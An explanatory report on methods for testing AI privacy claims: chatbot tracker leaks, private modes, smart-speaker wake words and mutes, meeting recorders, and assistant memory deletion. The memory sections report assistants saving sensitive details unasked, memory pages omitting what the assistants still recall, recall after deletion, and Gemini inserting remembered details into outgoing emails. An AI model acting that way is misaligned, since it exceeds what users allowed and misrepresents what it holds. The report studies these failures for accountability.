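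A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from a piece of data and that nobody can simply decode. Advertising companies often exchange hashed email addresses. To find them, the tester hashes the test address with common methods such as SHA-256 and MD5, then searches the traffic for the results. Jazlan and colleagues also hashed upper-case and lower-case versions of the address, since changing one letter changes the whole hash. Hashing doesn't make an address anonymous, because two companies that hash the same address get the same string and can match their records.

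The tester then works out who owns the domain that received each match. This affects the totals because, for example, Google Analytics counts as a third party on Grok but not on Gemini, which Google also owns. As on ChatGPT, some data also leaves through the chatbot's own web address. Microsoft's Copilot sends session-replay data that way.

Finally, the tester repeats the session with private mode on, with cookies refused, and with both. The ordinary session with cookies accepted serves as a control. If the search finds nothing there, finding nothing in private mode is little evidence that the setting works. The tester also runs each combination several times, because companies show different versions of a site to different visitors. If a tracker fires in one session out of ten, the tester needs 29 sessions to have a 95% chance of catching it.

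### Ordinary chats

Jazlan and colleagues found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared some information with an outside company, and they counted 15 that passed on a chat's address or identifier. Those 15 seem to include Gemini, which contacted only domains owned by Google, so probably 14 sent an address or identifier to an outside company. Like Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside company. Duck.ai also removes users' IP addresses before it forwards their questions to the companies that run the models.

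Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records how visitors use a web page. On a chatbot's page, the recording includes the conversation. From ChatOn, Clarity received the user's question and part of the answer, which listed pharmacies that sell pregnancy tests. Clarity also received the user's name and email address from all three services because these details appeared on the page.

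The chatbot companies could have prevented this by hiding the conversation from Clarity's script or keeping the script off those pages. All three name some outside recipients in their privacy policies but leave out Clarity. Copilot also uses Clarity, but Jazlan and colleagues saw no readable text in that traffic, only message identifiers and the order of the messages.

Other leaks came from ordinary features. Genspark included the user's whole question in a request for a Google map. Claude and Mistral sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, a customer-support service, as soon as the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the support window.

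Jazlan and colleagues sent one prompt per session and stopped recording when the answer was complete, so they could have missed trackers that fire later. Bekos and colleagues tested for these later trackers between 6 and 20 May 2026 by sending two prompts in separate chats, moving between the chats and then ending the session. Of the 42 chatbots they tested, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words.

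They then examined nine of the leaking services one action at a time. Submitting a prompt exposed the prompt or title on six of them, while opening an earlier chat exposed the title on all nine. Some trackers report a page view before the chatbot has written a title, so they collect the title only when the user returns to the chat. A test that ended after the first answer would therefore have found no leaked titles or prompts on QuillBot, Manus or ChatOn. On Writesonic, deleting a chat also sent its title to Google Analytics.

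Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request and didn't change the privacy settings, so their figures show what happens by default. Jazlan and colleagues didn't evaluate cookie choices either.

### Refusing cookies

Researchers in Madrid tested what happens when users refuse cookies on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. They varied the account type, login, cookie choice and private mode, and checked whether someone who wasn't logged in could open a chat's web address. They announced their results, which they called preliminary, on 6 May 2026 in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*.

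| Product | Still sent after refusing cookies | Stopped after refusing | Who could open a chat's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat address and title to Google Analytics, for logged-in free users | None reported | The owner, unless shared |
| Claude | Email and chat address to Intercom, for logged-in users | Data to Meta and Datadog | The owner, unless shared |
| Grok | Chat address and title to Google Analytics | Data to Meta and TikTok | Anyone, by default |
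| Perplexity | Email and chat address to Datadog, hashed email to Singular | None reported | Anyone, for chats by logged-out users; otherwise the owner, unless shared |

Refusing cookies therefore stopped some transfers on Claude and Grok, but not all. A company might defend some of the remaining transfers as essential. Anthropic, for example, could say that it has to identify the customer using a support window. It is harder to justify sending a support service the address of every chat the user visits, even when the user never asks for help.

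Neither an ad blocker nor a traffic recording can catch data that a company forwards from its own servers. The IMDEA researchers found signs of such forwarding on Claude, in a configuration file that listed 11 outside services as destinations. For Meta, the file allowed email addresses through and blocked conversation titles. The file is good evidence of what Anthropic had set up, but it doesn't show what its servers sent. On Grok, the browser sent data to xAI's own tag server after the third message in a session, so a test with a single prompt would miss it. The researchers say that server passed the data to Meta and TikTok. Both arrangements depended on the user accepting cookies.

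### Receiving a link and reading a chat

When a tracker receives a chat's address, the tracker's owner learns that a particular browser or account visited that chat. The owner can read the chat only if the address opens for outsiders. On ChatGPT and Claude, outsiders with the address could not read a conversation unless the user had shared it. Anyone with the address could open a Grok chat or a logged-out user's Perplexity chat.

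In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner argued that the IMDEA researchers had made their results sound worse than they were. The researchers conceded that they had no evidence of trackers reading conversations, and the links could have given access to content only on Grok and in some uses of Perplexity. The criticism is fair, but the narrower findings still matter. A chat title such as "Numbness in left hand" reveals the subject even if nobody opens the chat. Perplexity's web addresses also included about the first 30 characters of the user's question.

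IMDEA's researchers found one case of message text reaching a tracker. When a Grok user shared a conversation by public link, Grok put some of the text into the page's hidden description, and TikTok's tracker collected it if the user had accepted cookies. The user had chosen to make the chat public but probably had not chosen to send any of it to TikTok.

A tester can check whether a recipient could have read a chat by opening the recorded address in a clean browser without logging in. If the chat appears, the recipient could have read it, but proving that somebody did would require the recipient's own records. Reports should state exactly what each company received, whether that was an identifier, a title, the prompt or the whole conversation, since "leaked conversations" could mean any of these.

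### Two findings about private mode

Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test on the seven chatbots in their sample with a private mode: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen Chat. In private sessions, they found no conversation content or identifying information going to third parties, though five chatbots still contacted Datadog, Google or Mapbox. The IMDEA researchers, by contrast, wrote that chat addresses and potentially identifying data reached outside companies whether or not people used private mode.

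The two teams may have measured different parts of a visit. For private chats, Jazlan and colleagues started recording only when the private session began, which excluded earlier traffic from the ordinary page. But most people open the ordinary page first, and Claude would probably have sent their name and email address to Intercom before they switched to a private chat. IMDEA's researchers don't give a starting point for their private sessions, but they say Claude sends data to Intercom throughout every logged-in session, including the current page's address about every two minutes. A short test with one prompt could easily end before the address is sent again.

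The test date matters most for Perplexity, which removed Meta's trackers on 3 April 2026. The IMDEA researchers first noticed trackers there before the removal. Jazlan and colleagues published later that month and didn't list Perplexity among the services on which they saw Meta's tracking cookie, which suggests they tested it after the removal. If so, their clean private session isn't evidence of what Meta received in March.

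The teams also differed in the accounts they used. Jazlan and colleagues created one new account per service, while IMDEA's team compared logged-out, free and paid use. Their findings on Perplexity conflict even for ordinary chats. IMDEA's researchers recorded Datadog receiving chat addresses every time, whereas Jazlan and colleagues found no chat address or identifier going to any third party. Private mode can't explain that difference, so something else about the tests must have varied, such as the version of the site or the way each team searched.

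The UC Davis evidence is stronger on the narrower question of what leaves the browser during a private chat. Jazlan and colleagues describe how they tested private mode and report the result separately, while the IMDEA researchers make a general claim without breaking it down by product. But the UC Davis result comes from one session per chatbot. It also doesn't cover the chatbots with the worst leaks, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, because they have no private mode.

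The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Jazlan and colleagues highlight a fall from 178 to 13 in the number of pairings between a chatbot and an outside domain. But the 178 covers all 20 chatbots, while the 13 covers only the seven with a private mode. (The paper lists seven, but the project page says ten.) A single chatbot can add many pairings: SeaArt alone contacted 13 advertising companies in one ordinary session. A fair comparison would use the same seven chatbots in both modes.

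A new test could settle whether today's products track private chats. The tester would record from the first page load, note when private mode came on, send several messages and reopen an earlier chat. The test couldn't reproduce the conditions of April 2026, because OpenAI and xAI have since removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues found collecting titles on ChatGPT and Grok. Even if the test found no tracking, the companies could later start tracking private chats without contradicting notices that don't mention tracking.

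### The Perplexity Incognito complaint

On 31 March 2026, David Noel, a Utah man who first filed as John Doe, sued Perplexity, Meta and Google in federal court in California. He alleged that trackers on Perplexity had sent users' conversations to Meta and Google, even when users had turned on Incognito mode. According to Slashdot's *Perplexity's 'Incognito Mode' Is a 'Sham,' Lawsuit Says*, which quotes Ars Technica, the evidence came from browser developer tools, the same kind of recording the researchers used.

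Such a recording could have proved part of the case if it showed a request to Meta containing a question typed in Incognito mode. Noel also alleged that Perplexity used Meta's Conversions API, which sends data from server to server, and he would have needed Perplexity's or Meta's records to prove that. The complaint also seems inconsistent about who was affected. It alleges that Incognito failed even for paying users, but Local News Matters reported that the proposed class excluded subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans.

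*As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026) gives the on-screen notice for Perplexity's Incognito mode, as quoted in the complaint: "Threads you create won't save to your history and expire after 24 hours." The notice covers history and retention but doesn't mention trackers. Even if Noel had proved every transfer, Perplexity could have answered that the notice was accurate, and the dispute would have depended on what people understand by "incognito".

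Perplexity never had to make that argument. The Decoder reported that Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, said the company had not been served with the lawsuit, and that Meta pointed to its rules against advertisers sending it sensitive data. Google said that businesses manage the data they collect and are responsible for telling users about it. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) reports that Noel dropped the case on 1 May, before any defendant had filed an answer. He dropped it without prejudice, so he may file it again. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true, and Perplexity's removal of Meta's tracker three days after the filing isn't an admission.

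OpenAI has faced similar claims about ChatGPT, though not about a private mode. A user sued in May 2026, alleging that trackers had sent conversation topics and email addresses to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued in August that the user had agreed to terms under which it might disclose prompts to third parties. If a court accepted that argument, even a complete recording of the traffic would not be enough for the user to win.

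### Assistants built into the browser

An AI assistant in the browser can see more than a chatbot's website can, because it may read whatever page the user has open. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (USENIX Security, 2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues audited nine browser extensions with generative AI assistants and found that some shared page content, prompts and identifiers with third-party trackers. Bekos and colleagues note that this content could include what people had typed into forms. Cookie choices on a chatbot's website may not affect this sharing.

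Testers can use the same method for a browser extension, but its background requests may not appear in the page's network panel, so testers have to inspect the extension separately or route all of the browser's traffic through a recording program.

Someone could check an allegation in a lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser this way. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) reports that two Californians sued on 27 November 2026 over a setting that controls access to browsing history. They allege that after they turned the setting off, Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, along with identifiers for the device and visitor. The transfers allegedly came from extensions installed with the browser, and stopped in a tab only when the user began a conversation with the assistant there.

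A tester could turn the setting off, visit a page with an invented word in its address, and search Comet's traffic for that word. Finding it would support the allegation for the version tested. Not finding it would be weaker evidence about the period covered by the lawsuit, because Perplexity can update the extensions without the user doing anything. The tester would also have to compare the result with the setting's exact wording, since a promise not to read stored history might not cover the page currently open. The allegations have not been tested in court.

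## Testing listening controls on voice assistants and recorders

A smart speaker has to listen constantly to detect when someone addresses it, and it encrypts what it sends with keys its owner doesn't have. Testers therefore rely mostly on indirect signs, such as the device's lights, how much data it sends and the recordings listed in the user's account.

Companies make three promises about listening: the device won't record until it hears its wake word (such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google"), it won't send sound while muted, and the company won't keep recordings or let staff listen to them. A speaker can pass a test of one and fail a test of another.

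### How wake words work

A small model on the device continuously scores how closely incoming sound matches the wake word. When the score passes a threshold, the device starts sending audio to the company's servers, where larger models interpret the request.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. The Echo's model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB. The device scored sounds from 0 to 1, and above 0.57 it turned on its light and began uploading audio. It treated scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses and uploaded nothing. During music or a call, the 0.57 threshold fell to 0.43.

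Each upload included about half a second of sound from before the wake word, so "no recording before the wake word" wasn't literally true even when the Echo worked as designed. Amazon's servers then checked for the wake word again with a more powerful model. If that model didn't detect the wake word, the Echo stopped sending within a second or two, but if it also detected one by mistake, the Echo could upload ten seconds or more.

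A lower threshold means fewer missed commands but more false activations. The table uses invented rates to show this for a household that gives its speaker 10 commands a day and has speech from people or a television near it for 4 hours a day.

| Threshold | Commands missed | False activations per hour | Missed commands a year | False activations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.02 | 365 | 29 |
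| Low | 2% | 0.10 | 73 | 146 |

Even with the high threshold, at only one error per 50 hours of speech, the speaker makes an accidental recording about every 12 days. Users notice ignored commands more readily than accidental recordings, so companies have a reason to prefer a low threshold. Google began letting users adjust the sensitivity in April 2020.

### Playing speech without the wake word

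To measure false activations, a tester plays hours of speech near the device and logs its lights, its outgoing traffic and any new entries in the account's activity history. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in the UK. They used the subtitles to exclude moments when a character said the wake word.

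The highest reported rate is 0.95 false activations an hour. That probably reflects particular shows or conditions, because the worst speaker in the US tests, the Harman Kardon Invoke, activated at 54 distinct points in the 134 hours, or about 0.4 an hour. Most false activations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds. Most also occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat runs, so a phrase that gets no reaction when played once may still trigger the device on another run.

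Schönherr and colleagues played 13 day-long samples of television, news and other speech to 11 smart speakers, and used light sensors taped over the indicator lights to detect activations. Speakers set to the wake word "Alexa" activated by mistake about 100 times and Microsoft's Cortana nearly 200 times, compared with 16 to 23 times for Google and eight or nine for Siri. (The counts in the paper's text and table differ slightly.) For example, "a lesson" triggered "Alexa" and "OK, cool" triggered "OK Google". For most wake words, a second check on the companies' servers accepted about half of the false activations, but Microsoft's accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197.

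The two studies got different results for Apple's HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found 51 false activations in 134 hours, while Schönherr and colleagues found no more than nine in 312 hours. Different counting rules may explain part of the gap. Dubois and colleagues counted an activation as false unless the subtitles contained the exact wake word, so a character who said only "Siri" could have added to the total. Schönherr and colleagues excluded words related to the wake word and kept only triggers that worked again on replay. Anyone reporting a rate should therefore also report the counting rule.

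These results are mainly of historical interest, because Amazon has since introduced Alexa+, which uses large language models, and Google has been replacing Assistant with Gemini. The method still works, but some assistants now keep the microphone open after an answer so that the user can reply without repeating the wake word. A tester should time how long it stays open and count recordings made during that time separately from false activations.

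A test that finds no false activations must also run long enough to show that they are rare. If a speaker never activates during a test, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of hours tested. After 24 hours without an activation, the rate could still be 0.125 an hour, or more than 180 false activations a year in the household above. Showing that the rate is below 0.02 an hour would take about 150 hours without an activation.

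### Lights and encrypted traffic

The indicator lights worked well in both studies. For the Amazon and Google speakers, Dubois and colleagues found that the camera footage matched the activity history on at least 96% of false activations. Four filmed activations never appeared in the history, and in three of those cases the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The researchers did not consider secret recording a significant risk, which seems fair given so few cases, but the history was evidently incomplete.

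Schönherr and colleagues had better evidence for the Echo than for the other speakers because they broke into it and extracted its encryption keys. The Echo sent microphone audio only when its light was on. The other speakers' traffic followed the same pattern, except for Xiaomi's speaker, which seemed to upload sounds that nearly triggered it even though its light was off.

Without the encryption keys, a tester can see only when a speaker sends data, how much and where. The speakers that Dubois and colleagues tested had no server reserved for audio, so the destination didn't show whether the traffic contained audio. The researchers recorded a week of traffic from each speaker while it was idle, then asked it a short question at least 135 times. They set a cutoff halfway between the traffic in the busiest idle second and the lowest peak in traffic during a question.

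The Echo Dot sent at most 8.9 kilobytes per second while idle, and its traffic peaked at 15.5 or more when it was asked a question, so a cutoff of 12.2 separated the two. The HomePod sent up to 146 kilobytes in one second while idle, but a question could produce a peak of only 6.9, so no cutoff could reliably separate them. The activations the researchers inferred from the HomePod's traffic barely overlapped with those seen on camera.

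Traffic measurements work well for ruling out constant audio streaming, because even heavily compressed speech, at 2 kilobytes per second, adds up to about 7 megabytes an hour. Text is much easier to miss. Ten minutes of conversation at 131 words a minute, the average in the Netflix shows, comes to roughly 8 kilobytes of text. A device that transcribed speech itself could send all of that in one second and stay below the Echo Dot's cutoff.

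Devices send small pieces of information derived from sound. To keep advertisements from activating it, the Echo compared the sound it picked up with a list of known advertisements, and it regularly reported the matches to Amazon. Schönherr and colleagues warned that a company could use such matches to work out what people watch.

### Mute buttons

A mute button may cut power to the microphones or only make the software ignore their input. Either way, the user sees a mute light and the assistant stops answering.

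The tester first asks the unmuted speaker several questions, to confirm that they show up in the light, traffic and history. After muting it, the tester repeats the questions and plays several hours of speech, this time including the wake word. An answer, a new history entry or a burst of traffic the size of a recording would be evidence that the mute failed. Even if nothing happens, the speaker may still be picking up sound without responding.

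A more conclusive test is to open a spare unit and measure the voltage at the microphones' power supply with the mute on and off. If the voltage drops to zero when the mute is on, the microphones can't produce a signal. The tester then traces what controls the supply. If the button controls it directly, no software update can undo the mute, but if the main processor controls it, a fault or an update could turn the microphones back on. Muting through a phone app or a voice command depends on software and needs its own test.

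Yang, West and colleagues (2022) found in *Are You Really Muted?* that Cisco's video-meeting program, Webex, kept reading the microphone while users were muted and sent Cisco statistics about the sound, such as its volume. Webex didn't send the sound itself, but the researchers could often tell from the statistics what someone was doing, such as cooking or cleaning. Cisco then stopped the transmissions.

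### Keeping recordings and letting people listen

A tester can check whether accidental recordings appear in the account's history and whether they disappear on request. In 2020, Schönherr and colleagues found that Amazon and Google showed users their accidental activations, Microsoft didn't, and Apple gave no access to voice recordings. But in 2023, US regulators alleged that Amazon had kept Alexa recordings and transcripts after users asked for them to be deleted. Outsiders can't test whether people review the recordings. The public learned of this practice in 2019, when the press reported that employees were listening to assistants' recordings, and many companies then paused it.

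On 28 March 2025, Amazon made its speakers harder to check by withdrawing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting available to US users of three Echo models. With the setting on, the speaker transcribed requests itself and sent Amazon the text. Amazon said Alexa's new generative AI features relied on its cloud's processing power. It moved the setting's users to "Don't save recordings", under which Amazon receives the audio but promises to delete it after processing. An outsider could have tested the old setting by looking for bursts of traffic large enough to contain audio, but testing the new one requires knowing what happens on Amazon's servers.

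Accidental recordings have led to two large settlements, neither with an admission of wrongdoing. Google agreed to pay $68 million and Apple $95 million over Siri, according to Parameter's *Google Settles Voice Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*. Apple denied the allegations and said it had never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles.

In the Google case, which began in July 2019, users alleged that Assistant recorded them when nobody had said "Hey Google", and that outside contractors received some of the recordings. They also accused Google of using private conversations for targeted advertising, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denies all wrongdoing in the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026).

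A federal judge approved the settlement on 13 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10, but Google won't pay until the court enters a final judgment. The difference reflects a December 2022 ruling that let device buyers sue as a class, but not people whom Assistant had recorded by accident or whose recordings had gone to human reviewers. The settlement therefore doesn't establish how often Assistant recorded people by mistake or who listened.

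### Meeting recorders and smart glasses

One person controls an AI meeting recorder's settings while the software records everyone. Plaintiffs suing Otter.ai allege that its notetaker recorded them without every participant's consent and that the company used the recordings to train AI. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Otter replied that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host.

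MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main wiretapping and voice-data claims against Otter.ai to proceed and dismissed the computer-hacking claims, with permission to amend. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so the ruling doesn't establish what Otter did.

Otter's notetaker can appear as a visible meeting participant, while Granola captures sound from the user's microphone and computer speakers, according to a lawsuit filed in July 2026. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that Granola offers notices for other participants, but the complaint alleges that these are off unless the customer turns them on. The complaint also alleges that, on some plans, Granola uses anonymized meeting data to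 improve its models by default. Participants without an account can't opt out. In *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg argues that Granola is in a weaker position than Otter because it doesn't use a visible bot.

A tester could check much of this by holding a meeting between three test accounts, with the recorder running on one. The other two accounts show what participants see, first with the default settings and then with notices enabled. The tester should also mute the recording user in the meeting program and say a made-up sentence aloud. A recorder that records directly from the microphone may still transcribe it, because the mute button belongs to a different program.

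A specific example of this kind can matter in court. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a complaint about Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, partly because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. Bleicher and Landis report that the judge also refused to let them seek an injunction, since they could turn the features off themselves. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

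Smart glasses bring the wake-word problem to more places. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action by a user who alleges that Meta's glasses recorded several conversations without their trigger words. Someone could test such a claim by playing dialogue near the glasses for many hours while recording the paired phone's traffic and checking the account's voice history. The test should cover the microphone separately from the camera, since a light that signals filming may not turn on when the glasses are only listening.

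### A company that claimed to listen

A product can also listen less than its seller claims. From 2023 to mid-2024, Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold local businesses a service called "Active Listening", which they said used conversations overheard by phones and other devices to target advertisements. Their marketing promised to capture "every casual conversation between two consumers", according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000*.

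The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, investigated and alleged that the service used no voice data. The firms had bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. They also told customers that consumers had opted in by accepting the terms of the apps they used. The FTC rejected that reasoning and said that collecting voice data on that basis would itself have been illegal.

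The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the FTC made its orders final on 26 August 2026 and that the firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The case undermines a widely shared piece of evidence that phones listen for advertisers, but it concerns only this service and doesn't rule out listening by other apps.

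An advertisement that seems to follow a conversation is weak evidence that a device was listening, because advertisers can also draw on browsing, location and purchased lists. A better test uses two identical phones with new accounts, one near a recording about an unusual product and the other in silence. The tester compares the phones' network traffic, microphone activity and advertisements, then swaps the phones and repeats the test.

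## Testing memory and its deletion

A tester can check whether an assistant has deleted a memory by telling it a fact, deleting the memory and then asking about the fact in a new chat. The answers are easy to misread because a product may store the same fact in several places and the model can sometimes guess it.

### How assistants store memory

A language model keeps nothing from one chat to the next. To give it a memory, the product's software stores text about the user and adds some of that text to the model's input.

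An AI product can remember things about a user by keeping a list of saved facts. If a user mentions a numb left hand, the model may write a short entry about it, which the software includes in later chats. ChatGPT's older saved memories work like this. Claude's current memory is similar, but according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it stores the entries in short files sorted by topic.

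Another way to implement memory is to write a summary of many chats and keep revising it. Claude's previous memory rewrote its summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT's newer memory updates its summary continually. OpenAI says this memory may also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

With retrieval, the software searches the old chats themselves and gives the model the relevant passages. Claude does this on paid plans and shows the search in the chat. Gemini refers to past chats and also generates what Google calls "personalized insights" from them.

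If the user deletes the chat about the numb hand, retrieval can no longer find it, but a saved fact remains because it is a separate copy. A summary keeps the detail until the software rewrites it. The detail may also have influenced other entries, such as a note that the user prefers dictating to typing. Such traces may be why Ramesh could still tell an edited memory from one that had never held the deleted conversation.

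In the version of Claude's memory introduced in August 2026, memory entries stay after the user deletes the chat they came from, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users have to delete those entries separately. In the older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a chat also removes its contents from memory within 24 hours.

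### Memories that users did not ask for

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested from OpenAI under EU privacy law and then donated. Sixty-five of the users had memories, 2,050 in total. Each memory update left a record in the exported files from an internal tool called "bio", so the researchers could trace every memory to the message that triggered it. They searched those messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" and found a request in only 84, leaving 96% of the memories with no detected request.

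A keyword search can miss requests. "Call me Sam from now on" contains none of the words on the researchers' list. The list is also in English, though most participants lived in Europe. The search can also count "I can't remember the name of that film" as a request. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share in a larger set of ChatGPT logs, where 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates happened without a command from the user. The result therefore probably isn't a quirk of one sample.

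OpenAI discloses that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so the 96% alone doesn't show a broken promise. It is easier to test a narrower claim in OpenAI's documentation, which said that OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues had an AI model label the memories, and it labeled 7% of them, or about 140, as containing data in the categories that EU law protects most strictly, usually health. Even if all 84 requests had concerned such data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories unprompted. This estimate is rough because the model agreed with human labelers only 74% of the time on a sample.

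CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that 28% of the memories contained sensitive personal data, but that figure covers personal data of any kind, including names.

Testers can use the same method on their own accounts by exporting their ChatGPT data and looking for the "bio" records, if OpenAI still includes them. An export shows which message led to a memory, so a tester can tell whether the product saved something because of a "remember this" command or a passing remark.

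### What the memory page leaves out

Jarin and colleagues ran the broadest test of memory settings so far, the FORGETMENOT audit, in June and July 2026. They used free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They considered but left out Meta AI and Perplexity, which dropped their memory features during the study, and Grok, whose bot detection kept interrupting the test.

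The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 details, ranging from a favorite food to a Social Security number. The details served as canaries, so their values were plausible but rare. The researchers gave the assistants these details in two ways. In the first, the details came up during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, and the user never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the second, the user pasted in text whose wording could prompt the assistant to save its contents.

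The researchers tested three memory states: everything kept, chats deleted but saved memory kept, and both deleted. In each state they asked five kinds of question. One was general ("What do you remember about me?") and another asked about each detail by name. With the other three, they tried to draw a detail out indirectly, through a task that needed it, a sentence to complete or an invented emergency. They repeated each test three times, for a total of about 3,800 sessions.

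The table shows how many of the 83 details turned up in the ordinary-task condition after the researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. The last column comes from adding the gaps Jarin and colleagues report to the number on the memory page.

| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
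| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory page did. Claude had no gap, so its page passed this test, although Anthropic has since redesigned Claude's memory system. Gemini and Copilot had wide gaps because their pages showed nothing. The average gap grew to 25.5 points in the pasted-text condition, although Copilot's page did show 33 details there and Claude's gap was still under 4 points.

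The true gaps may be smaller. A detail counted as stored if the assistant revealed it even once, so repeated questions gave it several chances to guess. ChatGPT gave the right detail in 35% of its answers to specific questions, but it revealed 71% of the details at least once. A model with a 5% chance of guessing a detail on each attempt has a 14% chance of guessing it at least once in three attempts. Some answers may also have come from chats that the company had not finished deleting, which is a different problem from a hidden memory.

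Asking an assistant what it remembers, as OpenAI suggests users do, is not a reliable test of its memory. When asked, Claude mentioned only 5 of the 21 details on its memory page.

What a gap shows also depends on what the company promised. OpenAI says its summary may omit things, so a missing detail doesn't contradict its documentation. Anthropic now promises that users can "see exactly what Claude remembers", which one confirmed hidden memory would disprove. It also says that Claude never saves some information, including government ID numbers and financial account numbers, even if the user asks. The older Claude kept every financial detail in the ordinary-task condition, so invented numbers of these kinds would be good details to plant in a new test.

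### Remembered details in emails

Jarin and colleagues also checked whether remembered details could leave the product. They tested only Gemini, because the other assistants didn't send emails on their own. They gave Gemini email tasks with memory on and counted a detail as leaked if it arrived in the recipient's inbox but had not appeared in the current conversation.

Gemini leaked the detail in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once. The leaked details included a home address, immigration status and a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport and phone numbers leaked less often, at a rate of 10%.

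The researchers designed their prompts to bring out these details, so 31.9% isn't an estimate of how often Gemini would do this with an everyday request. But the test does show that memory deletion can come too late, because clearing Gemini's memory doesn't remove a detail that is already in someone else's inbox.

### What companies promise about deletion

The help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft used in the table differ in what a deletion covers and whether they give a deadline. Microsoft's page on the personal version of Copilot covers the app released on 18 August 2026, after the audit.

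| Product | What the user has to delete | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories and chats, separately | Up to 30 days for chats and for logs of deleted saved memories |
| Claude | Memory entries and chats, separately | None specific to memory |
| Gemini | The chat that contains the information | No number of days for chats |
| Copilot (personal) | Saved memories and chats, separately | None |
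| Copilot (Microsoft 365) | Every chat that mentioned the information, for details drawn from chat history | Seven days |

On its page about deleting Gemini activity, Google promises only to start the process immediately, but it says elsewhere that complete deletion usually takes about two months. If a user deletes something from a connected app, such as an email in Gmail, Gemini may keep using it for days.

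Turning memory off often does not delete it. Copilot's personal version keeps its saved memories when the user turns the feature off. ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats if the user turns memory back on. Claude lets the user either pause memory, which keeps it, or reset it, which deletes it.

Microsoft says that when a user turns off personalization from chat history in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot removes what it inferred from past chats after 30 days. If the user turns the setting back on within that time, Copilot cancels the deletion, so a tester who did this after a week to check whether the data was gone would prevent its removal. According to Microsoft, the seven-day limit in the table applies to a different action, deleting all the relevant chats.

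These delays mostly concern how long the company stores something, while a memory test measures whether the assistant can still use it. OpenAI says that deleting a saved memory stops ChatGPT from using it for personalization, and that the company may keep logs for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The 30-day allowance therefore doesn't clearly cover ChatGPT answering questions from a deleted memory. OpenAI also warns that deletions can take time to reach all its systems but doesn't say how long, so it could more easily defend ChatGPT recalling a deleted memory after two days than after two months.

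### What remained after deletion

For the last memory state, Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked their questions again. All five assistants still answered some correctly. The "before" column shows the average rate with chats deleted but saved memory kept, calculated from the audit's results in the same way as the "after" column. Replika's "before" rate is estimated from the average for all five assistants.

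| Assistant | Before deleting memory | After deleting memory | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.7% | 17.8% | 58% |
| Replika | about 22.5% | 15.4% | 68% |
| Copilot | 23.2% | 10.4% | 45% |
| Gemini | 13.7% | 3.7% | 27% |
| Claude | 12.6% | 2.1% | 17% |

The ranking by leakage partly reflects how much each assistant remembered before deletion. ChatGPT has the highest leakage rate after deletion, but Replika's rate fell by the smallest proportion. Claude has the lowest rate after deletion, and its rate fell by the largest proportion.

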